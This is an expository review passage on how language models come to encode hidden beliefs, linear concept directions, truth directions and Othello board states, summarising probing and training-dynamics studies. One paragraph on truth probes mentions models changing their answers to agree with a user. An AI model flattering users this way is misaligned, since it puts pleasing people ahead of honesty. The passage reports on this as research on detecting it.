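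Text has many hidden causes at once, and a joint belief over all of them would be very large. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side, each with a belief made up of three probabilities. At each step, the model saw one of 432 tokens, each standing for one combination of the five outputs, with nothing to mark its parts. A joint belief has 3⁵ = 243 probabilities that add up to one, so it needs 242 dimensions. Because the processes stay independent once the token is known, five separate beliefs carry the same information in only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Models with 480 dimensions, more than enough for the joint belief, gave similar results.

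The team then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more later only when there was enough noise. The loss alone would not favour separate beliefs here, so something in the way these networks learn favours them early on. The experiment cannot distinguish a belief from a prediction, because in all these processes each belief corresponds exactly to a set of next-output probabilities, as in the weather log.

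These results all come from regressions and measures of dimension, which do not show whether a model uses the beliefs it encodes. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback*. They trained transformers on the joint output of two small automata, each of which takes the other's output as its input. They then replaced the part of the residual stream that encoded the belief about one automaton with the belief from a different sequence. The model's next-token probabilities moved about 98 per cent of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the inserted belief. A half-strength replacement produced intermediate predictions. The method steered the model effectively for some of the processes they tried, but not all.

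### From synthetic processes to text

Shai and colleagues note that a hidden Markov model can represent any source of token sequences, including English, if it may have infinitely many states. That makes the theory general, but we can learn little from it about seasons or topics, because one such model has a separate state for every possible text so far. Infinitely many different hidden Markov models also produce the same sequences. The theory resolves this ambiguity by grouping together all pasts that imply the same future, so an ideal predictor must track every distinction that affects later text. Applying the theory to English concepts requires a further assumption about the data, that these distinctions coincide with concepts people would recognise.

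Size is another obstacle. The 2024 experiments used at most five hidden states, but for natural language the full belief would have more dimensions than any residual stream. A language model can hold only a compressed version, and the theory does not yet determine which parts the model keeps. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a toy process determines everything about its language, so a transformer that tracks beliefs there may not do so in real text.

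Models trained on real text can at least track beliefs when given a suitable sequence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes recover the beliefs from the activations of unmodified models, including Qwen3.5-9B, when the prompt contains a sequence generated by a hidden Markov model. For all but one of the processes, the activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the correct next-token probabilities did. The sequences were synthetic, so the result shows that pre-training produced this ability, but not that models use it on ordinary prose.

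### Why a concept would lie along one direction

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in a model, even though the model could store an inferred hidden cause in any form. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive this from the training objective and gradient descent. They assume that a list of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token, and that the value of every concept can be read off that token. The context determines some of the concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" specifies royalty but not sex, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

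The model has a vector f(x) for each context x and a stored vector g for each token, and the score of a token is their inner product. Taking the ratio of two probabilities cancels everything that depends on the rest of the vocabulary:

ln [ p("king" | x) / p("queen" | x) ] = f(x) · (g("king") − g("queen"))

Suppose that in every context that leaves sex open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman", and that the model has learned these odds. Then the difference vectors for the two pairs have the same inner product with every such context vector f(x), so they must agree within the space that those context vectors span. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real text need not satisfy it. If a history corpus mentions kings five times as often as queens, but men only twice as often as women, the odds differ. Jiang and colleagues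 extend the argument to concepts that depend on one another, but the conclusion weakens from a single direction to a low-dimensional subspace.

Their main contribution concerns contexts that do settle the concept. Let w₁ be the vector of a context that requires a male word, w₀ the vector of one that requires a female word, and v the difference between two tokens such as "king" and "queen". To make the wrong word's probability approach zero in both contexts, training has to reduce exp(−v·w₁) + exp(v·w₀). Each step of gradient descent changes v by an amount proportional to

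exp(−v·w₁) w₁ − exp(v·w₀) w₀

Every update to v is a combination of the same two context vectors, whichever pair of tokens v belongs to. No finite v brings the loss to zero, so v keeps growing and its starting value matters less and less. In such problems, the direction of v is known to converge to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. The differences for "king" and "queen" and for "man" and "woman" therefore end up parallel. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and they start out perpendicular and equal in length, their difference w₁ − w₀ lines up with the token differences too.

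This proof covers only contexts that settle exactly one concept, uses a simplified loss, and reaches exact alignment only after unlimited training. It also assumes that the wrong word has a probability of exactly zero, but "She became king" does occasionally appear in print. If the true probability is small but positive, the best v has a finite length and the argument from endless growth no longer applies. Finally, the proof requires each token to reveal all its concepts, and words with two meanings, such as "May", do not.

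In simulations with three to seven concepts, where the data satisfied the assumptions, the differences for a concept had average cosine similarities above 0.97. The pattern also appeared with random dependencies between concepts and with other training algorithms. The test on a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, was less strict. The team averaged the difference between context vectors for about 150 sentences in two languages, then compared the result with differences between word vectors for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference matched related word concepts better than unrelated ones, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

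### Representations as log posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, drop two of these assumptions. Their concepts can take more than two values, and neither the context nor the next token has to reveal them completely. The result connects a model's representations directly to beliefs. If c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, then

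f(x) ≈ A · [ln p(c₁ | x), ln p(c₂ | x), …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The probabilities in the brackets are posteriors, meaning the probabilities of the hidden concepts after reading the context.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. If the context x affects the next word y only through the concepts c, then for every combination

ln p(y | x) = ln p(c | x) + ln p(y | c) − ln p(c | x, y)

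If we average over the concepts that the word y suggests, the right-hand side becomes a weighted sum of log posteriors, plus a constant for the word, minus a remainder. The output layer makes differences in ln p(y | x) linear in f(x). With enough words whose vectors point in different directions, we can solve these equations for f(x), which gives the formula above. Contexts that differ in one concept then have representations that differ along that concept's directions. That would explain why linear probes work, and why adding such a difference to an activation changes the output as if the concept had changed.

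The remainder has to be negligible, which requires strong assumptions about text. The context and the next word together must almost determine the concepts. The words used to solve the equations must also carry nearly the same information about the concepts as one another, even though the matrix A consists of the differences in what they reveal. The first step assumes that the context affects the next word only through the concepts. This assumption fails for a repeated surname or a quotation unless the list of concepts includes that particular surname or quotation. Liu and colleagues also assume that the model's predictions are exactly right.

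The theorem in the full paper of *I Predict Therefore I Am* does not prove that the linear map is invertible, although the abstract in the conference listing describes it that way. An invertible map would let a researcher recover the whole posterior from a representation, but the map cannot be invertible for a realistic number of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while Pythia-1B uses 2,048 numbers to represent each position, so many different posteriors would have to share a representation.

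Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on real models are indirect, because nobody has a list of the latent variables behind real text. They used 27 sets of word pairs, where the words in each pair differ in a single concept. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the paired words' representations and trained a classifier to tell the two sides of the pairs apart. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, the classifier's weights aligned with that concept's average difference and not with those of other concepts. This is weak support for the theorem, because the weights of a classifier trained on two groups of points tend to point from one group to the other, regardless of what produced the points.

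The formula also differs from the belief geometry of the synthetic experiments, which is linear in the probabilities rather than their logarithms. In the weather log, a second "dry" raises the belief from 0.74 to 0.835, a smaller change than the earlier step from 0.567 to 0.74. In log odds, the two steps are closer in size, at 0.58 and 0.77 respectively. Both descriptions could hold at once, because the residual streams in those experiments had many more dimensions than the beliefs. Over a moderate range of probabilities, the two descriptions would also be hard to distinguish with a probe.

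### How good a predictor has to be

No language model predicts perfectly, and these conclusions weaken as predictions get worse. In the weather log, a model could ignore the hidden pattern, use only the last word and still be within 0.013 nats of the best possible loss at the third word. A proof about optimal predictors therefore applies to a real model only if the model's loss is closer to the best possible loss than it could be without tracking the concept.

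Shulei Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, makes the dependence explicit for the geometry of token vectors. For a perfect predictor that meets certain regularity conditions, tokens that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors. For an imperfect one, the relation between the two kinds of distance holds up to an error of

√(prediction error / frequency of the rarer token)

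on a scale where the distance between two sets of contexts runs from 0 to 1. For a word that makes up 1 per cent of the text and a prediction error of 0.0001 nats, this is 0.1, which leaves a meaningful guarantee. For a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens and an error of 0.01 nats, it is 10, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The word's vector may still be in the right place, as experiments often find, but the proof does not account for it.

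### Contexts that occur only once

The theories above take the true probabilities of the next word as given, but a predictor has to learn them from examples. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from the examples. They build a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, and enter 1 if the word ever follows the context in training and 0 if it doesn't. They then subtract the average from each column and split the table into its principal components. Each component, which they call a concept, assigns a number to every word and every context.

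A table of four words and their contexts shows how a concept emerges. Suppose "dog" and "cat" both follow a general context about animals, "rose" and "oak" both follow one about plants, and each word also has one context of its own, such as "the pet that barks is a" for "dog". The table's strongest component separates the animals from the plants, with a strength (singular value) of √3. The other two components, which can separate "dog" from "cat" and "rose" from "oak", have a strength of 1. According to Zhao and Thrampoulidis, the time needed to learn a component is inversely proportional to its strength, so the model learns the broad split in about 58 per cent of the time it takes to learn the finer ones. A two-layer transformer trained on a larger table of organisms followed this order, distinguishing animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and learning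 narrower categories, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

On short contexts from children's stories and Wikipedia, single components often had no clear meaning, but combinations of the signs of the first five to seven components picked out past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. GPT-2's word vectors also yielded interpretable groups. The theory assumes that each context's vector can take any value, regardless of the words in the context, and that the vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words. Neither assumption is true of a real transformer. The timing result also requires a squared-error loss instead of the usual one.

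The largest difficulty is that the concepts come from words that share a context, but most long contexts have only one continuation. For their analysis, Zhao and Thrampoulidis chose frequent contexts of two to six words, which have many continuations. Without the two general contexts in the small table, each remaining context has one word of its own. All three components then have the same strength, and "dog" is no nearer to "cat" than to "oak".

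Neural collapse is the same outcome in classifiers trained until the loss approaches zero. Examples with the same label converge on a single point, and if the labels are equally common, the points for different labels end up equally far apart. An image classifier in this state would place cars as far from trucks as from dogs.

*Structure Before Collapse*, by the same two researchers and the linguist Isabel Papadimitriou, tests what happens before models reach that state. In the simplest of its three invented languages, each of 800 inputs has a unique ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle", and the correct output is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels makes "red circle" closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Yet by epoch 30, the transformers placed inputs with a shared colour or shape near each other, and in some models this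 grouping accounted for almost all the structure. By epoch 10,000, the largest model had moved towards equal distances. The largest models also showed the clearest structure early on, so a lack of room cannot explain the grouping.

The second language had a simple grammar in which the subject and verb together limited the possible objects, and the third had nested phrases. Both showed the same rise and fall, though in the third language narrow models kept more of the structure to the end. To explain the pattern, the researchers analysed a model that adds up the vectors of the words in a context and rescales the sum to a fixed length. They proved that the first step of gradient descent, from a suitable starting point, moves contexts that share attributes closer together, provided several contexts share each label. They also proved that the structure is gone if training reaches a global minimum.

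The early structure comes from repetition inside the contexts. Each full context is unique, but "dark red" appears in many of them, and every update to its vector affects them all. Both the usual neural-collapse theory and the 2025 analysis assume that context vectors can be chosen freely, which rules out this effect. Real text has the same kind of repetition, since nearly every word and phrase in a unique paragraph also occurs elsewhere.

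The later loss of structure is less likely to carry over to language models. The toy models were trained on the same examples thousands of times and made one prediction for each. Language models are usually trained on most of their text about once, so they have little chance to memorise the answer to every context. They also make a prediction at every position, and the first few words of a document recur with different continuations. The researchers leave open whether those short contexts help to establish semantic structure or are too small a share of the training signal to matter.

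### How the alignment changes during training

A rise followed by a decline also appears in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study a network with two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measure "abstraction" as the cosine similarity between two differences in the network's representations, one between red squares and red circles and the other between blue squares and blue circles. A value of 1 means that shape has the same direction regardless of colour. Complete neural collapse would give 0, because it makes the points equally spaced, and the differences between separate pairs of equally spaced points are perpendicular.

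The network is linear, with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. The solution depends on a ratio ν, which compares how strongly shape and colour interact with how strongly shape acts alone. It has one value for the inputs, ν_x, and another for the targets that the network learns to produce, ν_y. At the end of training,

abstraction = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

With ν_x = 0.4 and ν_y = 0.1, the result is 0.67. If either ratio is zero, the result is 1, so clean inputs can make up for noisy targets. The network usually overshoots the final value before reaching it. When the initial weights are very small, abstraction climbs close to 1 and stays there for a time that grows with the logarithm of the inverse of their size before declining. A researcher who stopped training during that period would conclude that the alignment was permanent.

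In a simple counterpart to the invented languages, each of the four combinations of colour and shape has its own unrelated label, so ν_y = 1. If ν_x = 0.25, the inputs have an abstraction of 0.6, and the formula gives 0.33 for the trained network. Yang and colleagues also solved deeper linear networks, in which the targets have more influence and the inputs less. With six hidden layers, the final value would be about 0.1. In this model, training on labels unrelated to the concepts only partly removes the concepts' structure, and what remains comes from the inputs.

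These solutions qualify Jiang and colleagues' result that alignment always becomes perfect in the limit. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model may finish with imperfect alignment even after long training, because each next-token target is a single sample from a distribution and so can be noisy. The two results use different losses and data, and do not contradict each other. The exact solutions assume that the output weights adjust instantly and that the two concepts affect the data symmetrically, but nobody has shown that text has this symmetry.

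The team tested several predictions on small image networks, where smaller initial weights raised the peak in alignment and greater depth improved final alignment. For language, they tested a different prediction, that common nonlinear functions in a network's neurons weaken alignment. They removed the nonlinear function from the last feed-forward block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open Google model, and measured alignment for 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish words. Alignment improved for all 18, and the accuracy of probes on new examples rose by about one percentage point on average. Because the experiment used the finished model, it does not show whether alignment in a language model rises and falls over pre-training as it does in the solved network.

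## A direction for truth in a one-layer transformer

The theorems on linear directions start from a given list of concepts, and most assume that the next word reveals them. Truth is a harder case, because the next word rarely shows whether a sentence is true. Yet probes can detect truth from a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" through Llama-2 models and found a direction in the residual stream that separated true statements from false ones. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

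The direction does not just track how probable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so the probable sentences of this kind tend to be false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling which of these sentences were true. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the most effective direction moved the model's true-or-false output 85 per cent of the way to its usual output for true statements.

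None of this explains why the direction exists. Pre-training text contains many false statements and rarely labels them as false, and the loss rewards a model for predicting the text whether or not it is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a model small enough to show one way next-token training can produce a truth direction.

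### What a model gains by tracking truth

They hypothesize that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

The team reduces this idea to synthetic sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Each subject has one correct attribute. In a fixed share of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest the data generator draws both at random. The sequences contain no other words, so the model cannot rely on style or source. "True" here means only that the attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training.

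An illustrative calculation shows what the first pair is worth. Suppose that 80 per cent of sequences are true, that there are 1,000 possible attributes, and that a model has memorised every correct one. If it ignores the first pair, its best prediction for the second attribute gives 0.8002 to the correct one and 0.0002 to each of the others:

loss = −0.8002 ln 0.8002 − 999 × 0.0002 × ln 0.0002 ≈ 1.88 nats

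A model that checks the first pair can be certain of the second attribute in true sequences and spread its probability evenly in false ones:

loss = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ln 1000 ≈ 1.38 nats

The check lowers the loss by about 0.50 nats. The first pair is a very slightly imperfect guide to whether the sequence is true, because a random attribute is correct once in a thousand draws. The reduction is largest when half the sequences are true, and is only about 0.06 nats when 99 per cent are true.

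### How stored and stated attributes cancel

The simplest version of the model has one attention head, which gives equal weight to every position so far, and no feed-forward neurons. A normalisation step then rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length, as similar steps do in nearly all transformers. Every token has one direction that marks its presence in the input and another that raises its score as a prediction. The team trained only the matrix that determines what the head writes for each token it reads. Leaving out differences in strength, the trained matrix works like this:

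written for "France" = predict(Paris) − France

written for "Paris" = France − predict(Paris)

The first line contains the memorised association, and the second is its reverse. When the head reads "France Paris", the two contributions cancel. When it reads "France Rome", it writes

predict(Paris) − France + Italy − predict(Rome)

and nothing cancels. A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one.

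A linear probe cannot detect this difference before normalisation. The head adds separate contributions from the subject and the attribute, so any weighted sum of the activations has the same total for the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" as for the false pairs "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". Therefore, no threshold can put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

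Normalisation turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction. At the first attribute, the vector also contains a code for the token and a code for its position, each of length 1. If every strength in the matrix is 1, a true pair adds nothing to these codes, and the squared length is 2. A false pair adds four terms of size ½, because the head averages over two positions, and the squared length becomes 3. Rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the position code to 1/√2 (about 0.71) for a true pair and 1/√3 (about 0.58) for a false one. The position code is the same in every sequence, so a probe can separate true from false by its size.

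The same rescaling changes the model's confidence in the second attribute. If the second subject is "Spain", the head also writes predict(Madrid). After a true pair, "Madrid" scores well above the alternatives. After a false pair, the leftover terms take up part of the fixed length, which lowers the score of "Madrid", and the leftover predict(Paris) ties with it. The model's probabilities become flatter, as they should when the second attribute is random. The truth direction and the change in confidence both come from the length of the vector, and this small model has no separate step that uses the truth direction to adjust confidence.

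### How gradient descent builds the mechanism

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out three steps of gradient descent from zero weights, in a version without position codes. The first step, on the loss for the first attribute, stores the associations between subjects and attributes. In the second step, on the same loss, the head also learns to subtract the subject, because under normalisation a score can rise when the rest of the vector shrinks as well as when its own component grows.

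The third step uses the loss on the second attribute. The terms left over from the first pair weaken the prediction of "Spain", so the gradient acts to remove them. In true sequences "Paris" always appears with "France", so the gradient makes the head's outputs for the two words offset each other. False sequences pair subjects and attributes at random, so their effects average out to almost nothing when the vocabulary is large.

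The cancellation therefore comes from the true sequences, and the derivation holds even if the training data contain no false ones. Trained only on true sequences, the simplest model still learned to separate true sequences from false ones. This does not fit the hypothesis well, because tracking truth does not improve prediction when every sequence is true. But when the team also trained the attention weights, purely true data no longer produced a truth direction. Their analysis suggests that this is because the head learns to attend to the second subject and ignore the first pair. A few false sequences may prevent this by keeping the first pair useful, but the analysis does not prove that they do.

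### First memorising, then separating

In the main experiment, the team trained every part of a one-layer model on data with 512 subjects and 512 attributes, in which 99 per cent of the sequences were true. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the associations and correctly predicted more than 99 per cent of the attributes in true sequences. It assigned an equally high probability to the memorised attribute in false sequences, where that prediction was nearly always wrong. A linear separation of true from false sequences appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the probability the model assigned to the memorised attribute in false sequences fell.

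The order makes sense because a model has to store the correct attribute before it can compare that attribute with the stated one. As in the simplest model, a probe succeeded only after normalisation. The delay grew as false sequences became rarer, but separation still appeared when only one in a thousand was false. The theory does not yet predict how long the delay lasts.

Models with more layers can arrange the computation differently. In four of five three-layer models, the comparison took place at the first attribute, and a later layer copied the result to the second subject.

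The team then trained small transformers with feed-forward neurons on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts, again pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. These models also memorised the facts first and separated true from false later. Each model was trained on a single relation, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that one truth direction would form across many relations.

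### Tests on news articles and pretrained models

To check whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both "false" in 0.09 per cent of cases, about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it appears, because a "false" label of this kind marks an event that the article presents as not having happened. The sentence "The talks did not take place" contains such an event but may well be true.

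In Llama-3-8B, the team measured the probability of the correct answer in sentences about the languages people speak. The loss on the correct answer was 1.52 nats higher after two false sentences than after two true ones, which means its probability was about four and a half times lower. A linear probe separated true from false statements with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and final layers. The team then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and added three times the result to the activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

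These results show that Llama-3-8B adjusts its predictions depending on whether the preceding text is true, and that the truth direction can influence those predictions. They do not show that clustered falsehoods in the training data produced the direction, because a model that had learned to continue any pattern in its prompt might also give wrong answers after wrong answers.

The team used checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B to track how the direction develops over pre-training. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

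| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two abilities developed together, without the long gap seen in the small model. The team suggests that this is because a real model is continually trained on new facts. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the team found no sign that normalisation creates it. The results from the larger model therefore support the link between memorised facts and a truth direction, but not normalisation as the mechanism.

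### Other ways to learn truth from text

Real text also contains clues that the invented data lack. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that a model groups truthful sources by shared features, such as a formal style, and infers from the context which kind of source it is reading. They probed Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions, while it was reading a question. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 65 per cent, which is better than guessing. The model had not yet stated any answer, so this result cannot come from comparing a stated attribute with a stored one.

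Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on equations that each began with the name of a source. Probes predicted truthfulness better when some sources were reliable for every operation than when each source was reliable for only a few operations. Both accounts require the truth of one statement to be correlated with the truth of others, but they differ over how a model recognises truth. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model can recognise truth without style cues. They do not show that large models do this, and they describe their mechanism as probably one of several. Models may also learn to recognise truth from fact-checking websites, which label claims directly.

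A model may also learn as "true" only what is frequent or consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability shared among the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones. Matching the training frequencies would have given 50 per cent. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share never exceeded 49 per cent in the main experiments, although a later test with a different kind of rule found a small preference for the correct solution.

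The errors in the one-layer model's training data were all random. If unreliable sources all gave France the same wrong capital, the model might store both answers, and the mismatch that reveals a false pair would be weaker. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes cannot distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

### How far truth directions generalise

A probe might succeed because of the wording of the test statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the probes from four influential studies, including one on truth, with a baseline that uses only the input text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others. Even a probe that beats such a baseline may detect something narrower than truth in general.

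In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes classified similar statements almost perfectly. But up to layer 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The mechanism in the one-layer model would make the same mistake, because it detects only that "Australia" does not match the stored country. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, so the larger model must do something that the one-layer model does not.

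Probes also generalized poorly from simple statements to harder ones. A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 when tested on statements that required counting how many of five cities were in a given country. A probe trained on the counting task reached 0.82, so some of the information was present, but along a different direction. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic did much worse on calculations with two or three steps.

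In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, reordered their words or translated them, then trained new probes on the altered text. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less probable, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. If a truth direction depends on retrieving a stored fact, as it does in the one-layer model, it could fail whenever unfamiliar wording prevents that retrieval.

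A shared truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but barely beat chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised truth directions. In experiments on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the specialised directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one made it slightly worse. The direction that best detects falsehoods may therefore not be one the model uses to answer questions.

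Part of this pattern comes from later training. Probes for other kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please a user when the 70-billion-parameter model had only been pre-trained, compared with 0.62 after tuning. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found changes during pre-training too. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, they gave checkpoints of the open OLMo3 models examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then tested them on surprising claims, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As pre-training progressed, the models switched repeatedly between classifying claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true.

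## Othello board features that the next move does not need

In the board game Othello, many discs make no difference to which moves are legal next. It is puzzling that a transformer trained only to predict the next move still represents those discs. Language models raise the same puzzle when they represent something, such as the truth of a statement, that rarely helps predict the next word. The puzzle is easier to study in Othello because the rules determine exactly which discs matter at each turn.

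### Reading the board from a list of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may flip many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. Each token names the square where a player put a disc, such as C5. The records contain no boards, colours or flips, and do not state which squares are neighbours. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error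 rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the team trained the model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer. A small neural network used as a probe had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained transformer. To test whether the model used this information, the team adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach.

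Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes succeed if they classify discs by owner instead of colour. Their best probe distinguished "mine", "yours" and "empty" with 99.6 per cent accuracy, where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction can represent "black". Editing the board also became simpler, because adding a single direction to the residual stream at each layer was enough to flip a disc. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

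Some of the probe's accuracy could come from discs that never flip, so Garg compared it with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. A linear probe for ownership closed 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so the model must track most of the flips. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

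The board representation does not account for all of the model's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, so the researchers suggest that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves.

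### Boards that the model confuses

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly while tracking the board badly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without any information about the board.

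They therefore tested longer continuations. Two move sequences that lead to the same board must allow the same future games, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. Sequences that lead to different boards must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only after many moves. The team counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1 per cent.

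Transformers trained on routes through Manhattan did poorly on these tests. Nearly all of the best model's predicted turns were valid, and a probe identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time. But when two routes had reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the model scored only 0.50 out of 1 for accepting the same continuations after both.

The results for Othello depended on the training data. Li and colleagues had trained one model on random games and another on about 112,000 championship games. In the 2024 tests, the random-game model scored 0.98 for treating sequences with the same board alike, while the championship model scored 0.00. When a tenth of the moves were replaced with random legal ones, 97 per cent of the random-game model's games remained legal throughout, compared with only 5 per cent of the championship model's. Random moves are rare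 in championship play, so these games were also unlike the ones the championship model had learned from. The tests found no serious fault in the random-game model, which most of the interpretability work had studied.

In a second test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in transformers trained on large numbers of games. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes how they measured a model's inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn from a few examples. They built 100 small datasets, each with 100 game openings labelled 0 or 1. The labels were random, except that openings leading to the same board always had the same label. The team trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and recorded its predictions for other openings. If the model generalises by board, nearly every copy should give the same prediction for two openings with the same board, and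 fewer copies should do so for two openings with different boards.

The transformer's inductive bias scores were 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Its top predicted moves were legal 99.9 per cent of the time. The same network without training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure pre-training had not helped. Pre-training did help with questions about the board. When the team trained both networks to predict which colour had more discs, the pre-trained one was 95.6 per cent accurate and the other 75.4 per cent. A low score for inductive bias therefore does not mean that the board is missing from the activations.

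Vafa and colleagues suspected that the model groups boards by their legal moves. As they expected, its score for telling boards apart was lower when the boards had the same legal moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.625). The score for all pairs was 0.624, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare, and they explain little of the low overall score. More direct evidence for the grouping came from training another kind of network, Mamba, to reproduce the whole board. Even when Mamba got some discs wrong, its board often had exactly the right legal moves.

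### Three sources of training signal

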